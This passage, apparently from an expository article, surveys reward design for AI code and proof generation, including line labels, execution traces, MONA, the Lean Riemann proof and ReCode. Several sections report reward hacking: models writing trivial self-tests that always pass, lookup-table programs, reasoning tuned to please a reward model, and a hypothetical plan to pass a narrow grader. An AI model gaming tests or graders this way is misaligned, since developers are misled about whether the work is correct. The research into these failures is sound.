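The Pylint reward did best on all three benchmarks, but outside HumanEval it led the test reward by less than a point. Even on HumanEval, the gain may have little to do with finding defects, because rewarding the model just for presenting its code in a form the grader could extract gave 65.2. Ouyang and colleagues chose this setting because the model almost never passed the tests early in training, so it had little to learn from the test reward. On a second model, Dream-Coder, the advantage of static checking was smaller and depended on the benchmark.

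Pylint reports where in the code each fault occurs, but a single overall score discards those locations. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) keeps them by assigning each finding to the tokens responsible. It can't do the same for test results, so it spreads those evenly over the code. The localised findings label parts of a program only for general faults, and Pylint can't detect that a list with five entries is the wrong answer to this task.

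### Labels on single lines

Ye and colleagues came closer to labelling lines for correctness. They started from working programs and had a language model rewrite one line at a time, either changing what the line did or trying to preserve it. They then ran the tests on the altered program and labelled the new line positive if the program passed and negative if it failed. Changing the formula to `(n + 1) * n // 2` would give a positive label, and changing it to `n * (n - 1) // 2` a negative one.

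If altering one line makes a working program fail, the failure can reasonably count against that line, since the rest of the program is unchanged. This labels individual steps, although the evidence is still a test of the whole program. The label differs slightly from a step label on a proof, which depends only on the steps before it, because the lines after the altered one also affect whether the program passes.

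Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small code-writing model. They tested it on 100 MBPP problems with their extra tests:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 41.6% | 60.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 20.1% | 39.7% | 57.9% |
| PPOCoder, using test results | 18.5% | 42.4% | 61.9% |
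| Line-labelled reward model | 18.7% | 43.0% | 63.8% |

Line labels gave the best results with 10 or 80 attempts, but an outcome reward model did better with one attempt. With only 100 problems, the gap between 61.9% and 63.8% is about two problems. On test data, the reward model trained on line labels recognised only 84% of the good lines and 65% of the bad ones.

Dai and colleagues labelled lines by whether the program so far could still succeed. They had a model write up to 20 completions after a given line and marked the code up to that point correct if any completion passed all the tests. To save work, they used binary search to find the first bad line. As with similar methods in mathematics, these labels depend on eventual outcomes.

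For the loop program, this method could put the error on the last line, `return total`. After `total = 1` and the loop, a model can still write a final line that returns 0 when n is 0, so the method may count the earlier lines as correct. The label marks where success became unlikely, which may be well after the line a programmer would blame.

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 27.5% with test rewards alone to 30.1% when training also used the line-labelled model. Adding only line rewards produced part of this gain, raising the score to 28.5%, while using the line-labelled model only as a starting point for estimating future reward raised it to 29.6%. To stop the model from gaming the line rewards, Dai and colleagues divided each reward by the number of lines, so that longer programs earned no more, and gave comments a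 neutral label because they are easier to write than correct code.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) found that rewards based on running a complete program worked better than scores for individual lines of the accompanying reasoning. When three of its authors checked such lines by hand, they agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends basing rewards on execution when tests are available and using process rewards only as a supplement.

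### Finding the fault while the program runs

An *execution trace* records what a program does as it runs, including the values of its variables. For the loop at n = 0, it would show a total of 1 after the first line and a return value of 1. Anyone could work this out from the program and the input, so the trace helps only a reader who might make a mistake in doing so. A model without a trace has to simulate the program, and *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) points out that small chances of error at each step add up over a long run.

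*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) uses traces to decide which part of a program to penalise. When a program runs but fails a test, the method runs a reference solution on the same input and looks for the first point where the two programs' values differ. A language model helps match up the traces. Training then applies the whole reward signal to the code at that point and none to the rest. If the signal is −0.4 and the program has 20 tokens, ordinary training gives each token −0.02. If the first difference is in a line of four tokens, this method gives each of those tokens −0.1 and the others zero.

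This step label is similar in form to a first-error label, but it marks a difference from one solution, which isn't always an error. Suppose the reference solution starts its total at 0 and adds the numbers from 1 to n. At n = 0, the first difference is at `total = 1`, so the penalty falls on the loop program's first line, whereas Dai and colleagues' method could penalize the last. The same difference appears at n = 5, even though both programs return 15.

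The method also needs a reference solution with a similar structure. If the reference were the one-line formula, the loop would probably fail the comparison, and the method would spread the loop's penalty evenly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may exclude correct programs that take a different approach, though they say this seemed rare.

Their method solved 82.1% of HumanEval and 68.9% of MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% for the same training with the signal spread evenly. Training took 18% longer. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first gain is about five problems. Putting the signal on a random or later part of the program moved the results back towards those of even spreading, which supports the view that location matters.

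The results also depend on the model that compares the traces. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than even spreading, which suggests that poor localisation can cancel the benefit. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the trained model still wrote better code on HumanEval than the small model that had helped to train it, so it wasn't just copying that model's ability.

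Traces are less useful when the fault is something missing. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* reports that they help with slips such as a wrong condition, but not with a misread task, a wrong algorithm or missing functionality. Similarly, the Lean proof that left out the odd case contained no invalid tactic. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this problem in web page code by tracing only successes. If clicking a button works, the code that ran gets a larger share of the credit. If it doesn't work, the necessary code may be missing, so the method doesn't try to find a faulty line.

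### When the model writes its own tests

In the examples so far, someone other than the model supplied the tests. Farquhar and colleagues, who ran the loan-office experiment, also trained a language model on a task where it wrote both the tests and the program. The model first read a description of a coding problem and wrote ten tests. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended on the share of those tests that the program passed. The tests were therefore both the output of the first step and the measure used to grade the second.

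The first step had its own reward, which counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. A fixed language model gave each test 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected answer was right, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The score didn't depend on how well the tests covered the problem.

Suppose the model writes ten copies of a test that f(1) = 1. Every test is valid and correct, and the program `return 1` passes them all. Ignoring small adjustments, the total reward is 0.1 for the tests plus 1 for the program, or 1.1. If the model writes ten varied tests and its program passes seven, the total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the first choice. Under MONA, which doesn't let later rewards reinforce earlier steps, the reward for the tests is 0.1 in both cases, so training doesn't favour trivial tests.

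The results followed this pattern in ten training runs of each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, such as sets where every expected answer was the same. It scored highly on them and poorly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a model that scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave training room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected what the model tried.

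The labels on the first step did not prevent the trick, because each test was valid and correct even though the set as a whole covered too little.

Under MONA, the model can still cheat within the second step by writing a program that recognises each input and returns the expected answer, as the lookup table does. Farquhar and colleagues expect tricks that fit inside one step to be easier to detect. They also subtracted 0.002 from the reward for each character of code, which lowers the reward for long lists of special cases. But the penalty for the five-entry lookup table is only 0.016 larger than the penalty for the formula.

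## The thinking that produced the proof or program

A language model usually writes much more than it hands in. Asked to prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every n, it might first write:

1. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the values are 2, 6 and 12, so the claim is true for every n.
2. Perhaps n² and n are both even.
3. No, because 3² is 9.
4. When n is odd, n² is odd too, so treat odd and even n separately.

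Suppose the model then hands in the five-tactic proof with two cases, and Lean accepts it. Lean has checked every inference in the proof but none of the separate reasoning the model used to find it. In that reasoning, line 1 generalizes from three examples and line 2 is false. Neither mistake affects the proof, which doesn't use those lines.

Two attempts might produce the same proof, word for word, one after flawed thinking and the other after flawless thinking. Lean's result would be the same for both, but labels on the thinking would differ, so those labels are not outcome labels when the proof is the declared output.

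Labels designed for proofs also fit thinking badly. Line 2 is a guess, so it makes little sense to ask whether it follows from line 1. Testing that guess led to the right idea. The first-error rule would count everything from line 1 on as wrong, including a proof that Lean accepts.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone finds a result from how they defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, nineteenth-century writers already separated generating new knowledge from validating it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the two sides the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*.

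In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach used a mathematician publishing a new proof as one example. The published version is close to what he called a *rational reconstruction*, which presents thinking in the way people communicate it rather than the way it took place. A textbook proof might begin with n² + n = n(n + 1) even if its author first spent an hour trying examples.

Some philosophers, including Arabatzis in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, doubt that the contexts of discovery and justification can be cleanly separated. The four lines of thinking suggest one reason: line 3 gives a counterexample to line 2, so the search already contains a little justification. A model that sends partial proofs to Lean and reads the error messages mixes the two even more. The boundary that matters for labels is easier to locate, because it depends only on which text the checker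 checks.

### Two Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof, which also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and had no prose version when it was released.

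Alpöge (2026) described the search separately, in a short announcement. The search began with a simple "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas worked together. Alpöge looked for a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude then took the search much further. Claude also compiled the announcement's dated timeline, which starts on 6 October. Alpöge warned that some entries paraphrase an AI-written summary and might make no sense. The record of the search is therefore much less reliable than the proof.

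The search also affected the form of the proof. Alpöge suspected that the proof contained many strange and inefficient choices, and expected much shorter arguments to follow. Lean accepts an inefficient proof if every inference is valid.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds: the formal statement was the right one, the code compiled, the theorem it proved matched that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities left the explanation of the new ideas to later work.

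Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a rewritten proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the original is more than 200 times longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorem statements are identical and that both the original and the compact edition passed every check.

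Sernau's group had to rewrite and reorganise the proof to shorten it, because deleting unused code would not have been enough. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes an attempt by volunteers to delete everything the final theorem never used. They could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, but most of the rest built mathematical tools that the argument needed.

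Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from several AI models. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

| Document | Length | Does it prove the theorem in full? | Help for a reader |
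|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Yes | Comments in only one of 175,187 files |
| Compact Lean edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes | Much less to read, though the aim was short code |
| Readable Lean edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes | Clearer structure, documentation and reading guides |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | No | An explanation in the style of a mathematics paper |

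The original and the compact edition prove the same theorem and get the same outcome label. Labelling each tactic wouldn't separate them either, since every tactic in both would pass. If a developer rewarded passing proofs but penalised length, training would favour the compact edition over the readable one, which has about four times as much code. A strict grader of prose would fail Rubinstein's guide as a proof, although it may be the most useful of the four for understanding how the argument works.

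Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations, which people could technically read but which still needed to be written up properly, came second. The proof about the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three had Lean versions, so formal checking does not explain the ranking.

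A readable paper beside a Lean proof may not contain the argument that Lean checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result. They found that its Lean proof did not correspond to its written proof. In such a case, a pass shows that the theorem is true but not that the written argument works. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing only Lean. (The announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and the real length was about 60,000.)

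### Accepting a proof without studying it

Understanding the Riemann proof will take far longer than checking it did. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and one independent kernel accepted the full exported proof in about 28 minutes. Alpöge, who guided the work, admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

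De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an *intelligible* one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. The two usually went together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding some of its main ideas. AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede think that a real solution needs both, and they point out that an inspiring argument with gaps can also slow a field's progress.

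Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, discussed OpenAI's large October release of mathematics papers in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The essay appeared a week before the Riemann announcement. Friedman believes results that have Lean proofs, but calls believing them without studying the proof "basically an appeal to authority". On this view, mathematicians don't know a result is true until they have studied it and found it convincing.

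Friedman describes Lean as a mechanised version of the sceptic who resists every claim until the argument leaves no room for doubt. A human sceptic can also learn why a claim is true by trying to refute it. In an example Friedman takes from the writer David Bessis, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and in failing will see why it can't happen. Similarly, a reader who looks for an n that makes n² + n odd may notice that n and n + 1 can't both be odd. Running Lean on a finished proof that n² + n is always even doesn't give the reader that experience.

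However, the authority behind the Riemann certificate is unusually strong. Different people wrote the checkers, and anyone with enough computing power can run them again. Mathematicians also routinely use published theorems whose proofs they have never worked through. Friedman's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. It is more persuasive as an argument that having good evidence for a theorem differs from understanding why it is true.

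How someone obtained a Lean proof can affect how much they understand, even though Lean would accept the proof either way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) lets AI write Lean code when the aim is to check quickly that a theorem is correct. But Taylor thinks that formalising a theorem by hand, to the standard of Lean's main library, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it. The person has to work out the best way to state the theorem, the most efficient proof and which parts others could reuse.

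### Rewarding the thinking before a program

A program's test results are an even weaker guide to the thinking that produced it. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how closely the two were related. They had a model write 50 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, reasoning before each solution. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the reasoning. The researchers kept only the solutions whose code followed the reasoning.

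| Reasoning | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27.2% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23.3% |

Better reasoning went with a higher pass rate. The difference is small, but with so many programs it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 8,184 programs that passed, 62% came after flawed reasoning. Some flaws, such as a missing explanation, may not have affected the code, and the tests may have missed errors caused by other flaws.

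From these counts, the uncertainty about whether the reasoning is flawless is 0.932 bits before the test result and, on average, 0.930 bits after it, a reduction of only about 0.001 bits. After a pass, the uncertainty rises to 0.96 bits, because flawed and flawless reasoning are slightly more evenly balanced among the passes.

The judge could be wrong, since it agreed with human verdicts on 91 of 100 sampled cases. Even if it was wrong about 9% of all the solutions, and every mistake was to mark a passing program's good reasoning as flawed, about a quarter of the passing programs would still have flawed reasoning.

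Fan and colleagues then used the quality of the reasoning as a reward. To build a reward model, they had a language model write reasoning for programming problems and make better and worse versions of it. The worse versions had factual errors, missing links or a confused order. They trained the reward model to score the better version of each pair higher.

During training, each response had a block of thinking and a separate answer containing the code. The reward was

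R = F + T + T × Q

where F is 1 if the response has the right format, T is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and Q is the reward model's score for the thinking, between 0 and 1. In the correct format, a passing program with a thinking score of 0.8 earns 2.8, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 2.2. A failing program earns 1 however good its thinking is. The tests act as a gate, because the thinking score counts only after a pass.

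When all of a model's attempts at a problem pass, ReCode can still favour those with better thinking, while a reward based only on tests would treat them equally. If every attempt fails, the gate removes the thinking scores, so ReCode adds nothing. By contrast, Kim and Yun's labels for Lean tactics helped only when some attempts failed.

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the thinking score. The model solved an average of 50.4% of problems across nine sets of programming problems before this training, 54.9% after training on test results alone, and 58.5% after training with ReCode, which includes the thinking score. The ReCode version also used 23.4% fewer tokens on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, so longer thinking doesn't explain the improvement there.

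The 3.6-point improvement is less certain than it looks because nearly half of it comes from the easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems, where the percentages imply that ReCode solved about seven more problems out of 94. In mathematics, the same reward model raised the average over three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. The largest gain there came from two more correct answers on a 30-problem competition.

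When Fan and colleagues added the thinking score to every response, whether or not the code passed, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while the model's coding stopped improving. The model had learned to write thinking that the reward model scored highly. Weighting the thinking score by the share of tests passed also did worse than adding it only when the code passed.

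It is less clear whether ReCode works by recognising sound reasoning. On 219 human-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, the reward model scored the good one higher only 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Replacing it with a general-purpose reward model gave worse results over the first 500 steps, so what the score measures probably matters. But some of the benefit could come from having any reasonable way to break ties between passing programs. A run with random scores for those programs would help test this.

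ReCode also gives one score to the whole block of thinking instead of labeling its steps. This is closer to changing what counts as the output and giving a second verdict. The counts of flawed and flawless reasoning show that such a verdict can contain information that the test result lacks, and the training results suggest that some of this information is useful. It is still unclear whether labeling each step of the thinking separately would add more.

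### Does the thinking matter if the result is sound?

There is a good case for ignoring the thinking behind a finished proof of the right statement. A theorem is no less true even if someone found its proof through a bad guess. According to Arabatzis, Reichenbach left discovery to historians, psychologists and sociologists because he thought it couldn't be analysed logically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) gives a practical version of the case, in which Lean reduces mathematicians' need to check their work repeatedly by hand.

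A reliable check can make loose thinking more useful. Taylor uses Lean to set up "checkpoints" in papers of more than 100 pages, whose five or six main parts have to fit together at the end. Knowing that one part is sound makes it safer to take risks in the next. A developer who penalised every invalid line of thinking might discourage this kind of exploration, including false guesses like the one that led to the two cases for n² + n.

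This argument is weaker for programs, because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a model submits the lookup table for (n² + n)/2, which passes the tests at n = 1 to 5. In one attempt, its thinking states that the user needs only those five values. In another, it states that the grader will try only those five, so a list will be enough to pass. The programs and verdicts are identical, but a developer would want to know about the second attempt. (Byrnes's warning applies here too, since the written thinking may leave out something important.)

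People who want to understand a result need more than a pass, but a clear proof would usually help them more than a transcript of the search with thousands of pages of false starts. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone can ask for such a proof as a separate output and have experts grade it. The wish to understand is therefore a reason to demand more from the result, and only indirectly a reason to label the thinking.

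The thinking may matter more to someone who wants to reuse the ideas. In a September 2026 post, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so direct physical application was never the main reason to solve the problem. A finished proof may omit why one approach looked promising or where another failed. Alpöge's toy setting is the kind of clue that could help with a different problem, but Lean can check the theorem without it.

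The case for checking the thinking is strongest where nobody can check the result. Training on test results alone would also reinforce the flawed thinking behind many of the passes in Fan and colleagues' data. That may do little harm while tests or Lean can catch the bad results. But if someone asks a model trained this way for a business plan, its reasoning may be most of what they have to judge the plan by. ReCode offers only limited help, because its thinking score worked best when it counted only if the code passed its tests, and a business plan has no tests to pass.
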